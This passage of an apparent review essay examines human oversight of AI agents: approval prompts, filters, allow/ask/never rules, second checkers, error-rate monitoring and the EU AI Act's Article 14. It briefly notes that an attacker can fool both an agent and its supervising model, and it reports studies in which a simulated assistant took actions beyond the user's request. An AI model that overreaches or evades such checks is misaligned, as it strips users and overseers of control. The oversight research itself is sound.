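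Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because only users know what they want, and an instruction such as "fix this bug" omits much of it. They add that an attacker who can fool the agent may also fool a second model supervising it. They also treat the wide use of human approval as evidence that it is reliable. That argument is weaker, since a safeguard can be common because it is easy to build or shifts responsibility to the user. Even users who know what they want can be bad at recognising dangerous commands.

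This suggests dividing the work so that automated checks handle routine actions and clear dangers, and people answer the questions that depend on what they want. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and a person asked about all 1,000 catches 15% of the dangerous ones. On average, 8.5 get through. Now suppose a filter passes 950 actions without asking, including one dangerous one, and sends the person the other 50. If the person still catches 15%, about 8.7 dangerous actions get through, nearly the same number with a twentieth of the prompts. If fewer prompts raise the catch rate to 60%, only 4.6 get through.

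Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant gives some reason to doubt that the catch rate would rise so much. In it, 44 of the participants decided on only ten of the 18 actions, because a model had already approved the other eight. The ten they saw included all seven actions that went beyond the user's request. Having fewer and better-chosen prompts did not make these participants more careful. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on every action.

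The sessions were probably too short to show the benefit of fewer prompts, since even 18 decisions are unlikely to tire anyone. The prompts also had the same wording in both versions, so they didn't explain why the model had left a decision to the person. A prompt with the words "you didn't ask for this call" might work better than one that only describes the call, but Yan did not test this.

Another way to ask people less often is to let them set rules in advance. In Yan's study, 35 participants set "allow", "ask" and "never" rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the share of unwanted actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided every time (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The rules also did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was counted.

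The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which put the decision off until the assistant was about to act. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered. No task required private information, so "never" would have been the right rule for it, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

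"Ask" could still be a reasonable choice, because participants wrote their rules without knowing what the assistant would try to do, and a ban on all spending would have stopped it from booking a ride they needed. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might let people commit to more in advance.

Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later instead of assigning everyone at random, which weakens the comparison. The result was similar among the randomly assigned participants, although only 16 of them wrote rules.

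### Second checkers and error rates

A second checker adds less when some flaws are invisible to everyone, for example because the evidence isn't on the screen. Suppose that this is true of 20% of flaws and that each checker independently misses 12.5% of the rest:

each checker misses 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 30%

both miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 21%

If all their misses were independent, both would miss only 9%. A third checker would lower the 21% only to about 20%. To get more out of a second check, an organisation has to give the second person different evidence or a different method, and withhold the first person's verdict and the AI's recommendation until the second person has decided.

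Working in a pair can also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Students in Skitka's two-person crews made as many errors as those who worked alone. Le and Kunz found that complacency made people less willing to check AI output, and that this effect was stronger when they shared a task with colleagues than when they worked independently.

Some failures are hard for any one checker to notice because they appear only across many cases. If a system's error rate rises from 5% to 15%, most of its outputs are still correct. An organisation could detect the change by sending 100 random outputs a week to an expert for a thorough check, and investigating whenever ten or more are flawed. At an error rate of 5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. At 15%, it would detect the problem in about 94% of weeks.

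When thorough checks are impractical, counting how often checkers disagree with the system can help. A count would probably have revealed the decline in the AI's performance that most participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice. It only works if checkers record their own verdict before they see the system's, because checkers who follow a failing system will appear to agree with it.

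### What Article 14 requires

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it if necessary. The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2027 for systems in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations need to check the dates in the amended text.

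Awareness of automation bias is useful, but the experiments suggest that it is a weak safeguard. Teaching students about the bias reduced their commission errors by about a third but did not reduce their omission errors. Most of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, even in the group that was not warned, and some still followed it. The spacecraft experiment gives a reason to add practice on realistic failures, including cases in which the system stays silent.

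The power to override a system may also be less useful than it appears. A radiologist free to disagree with the AI may still go along with it to avoid a record of the disagreement. To make the power usable, an employer would have to give checkers enough time and make sure that reasonable overrides don't count against them.

Vicente and Matute point out that current laws don't define adequate human supervision or the skills overseers need. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so a company could train its checkers and install a stop button without knowing what share of flawed outputs the checkers catch. Tests with planted errors could measure that share, as well as how many of the missed errors were in outputs the checkers felt sure were correct.

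The Act goes further for software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match has less reason to look closely at the two faces.
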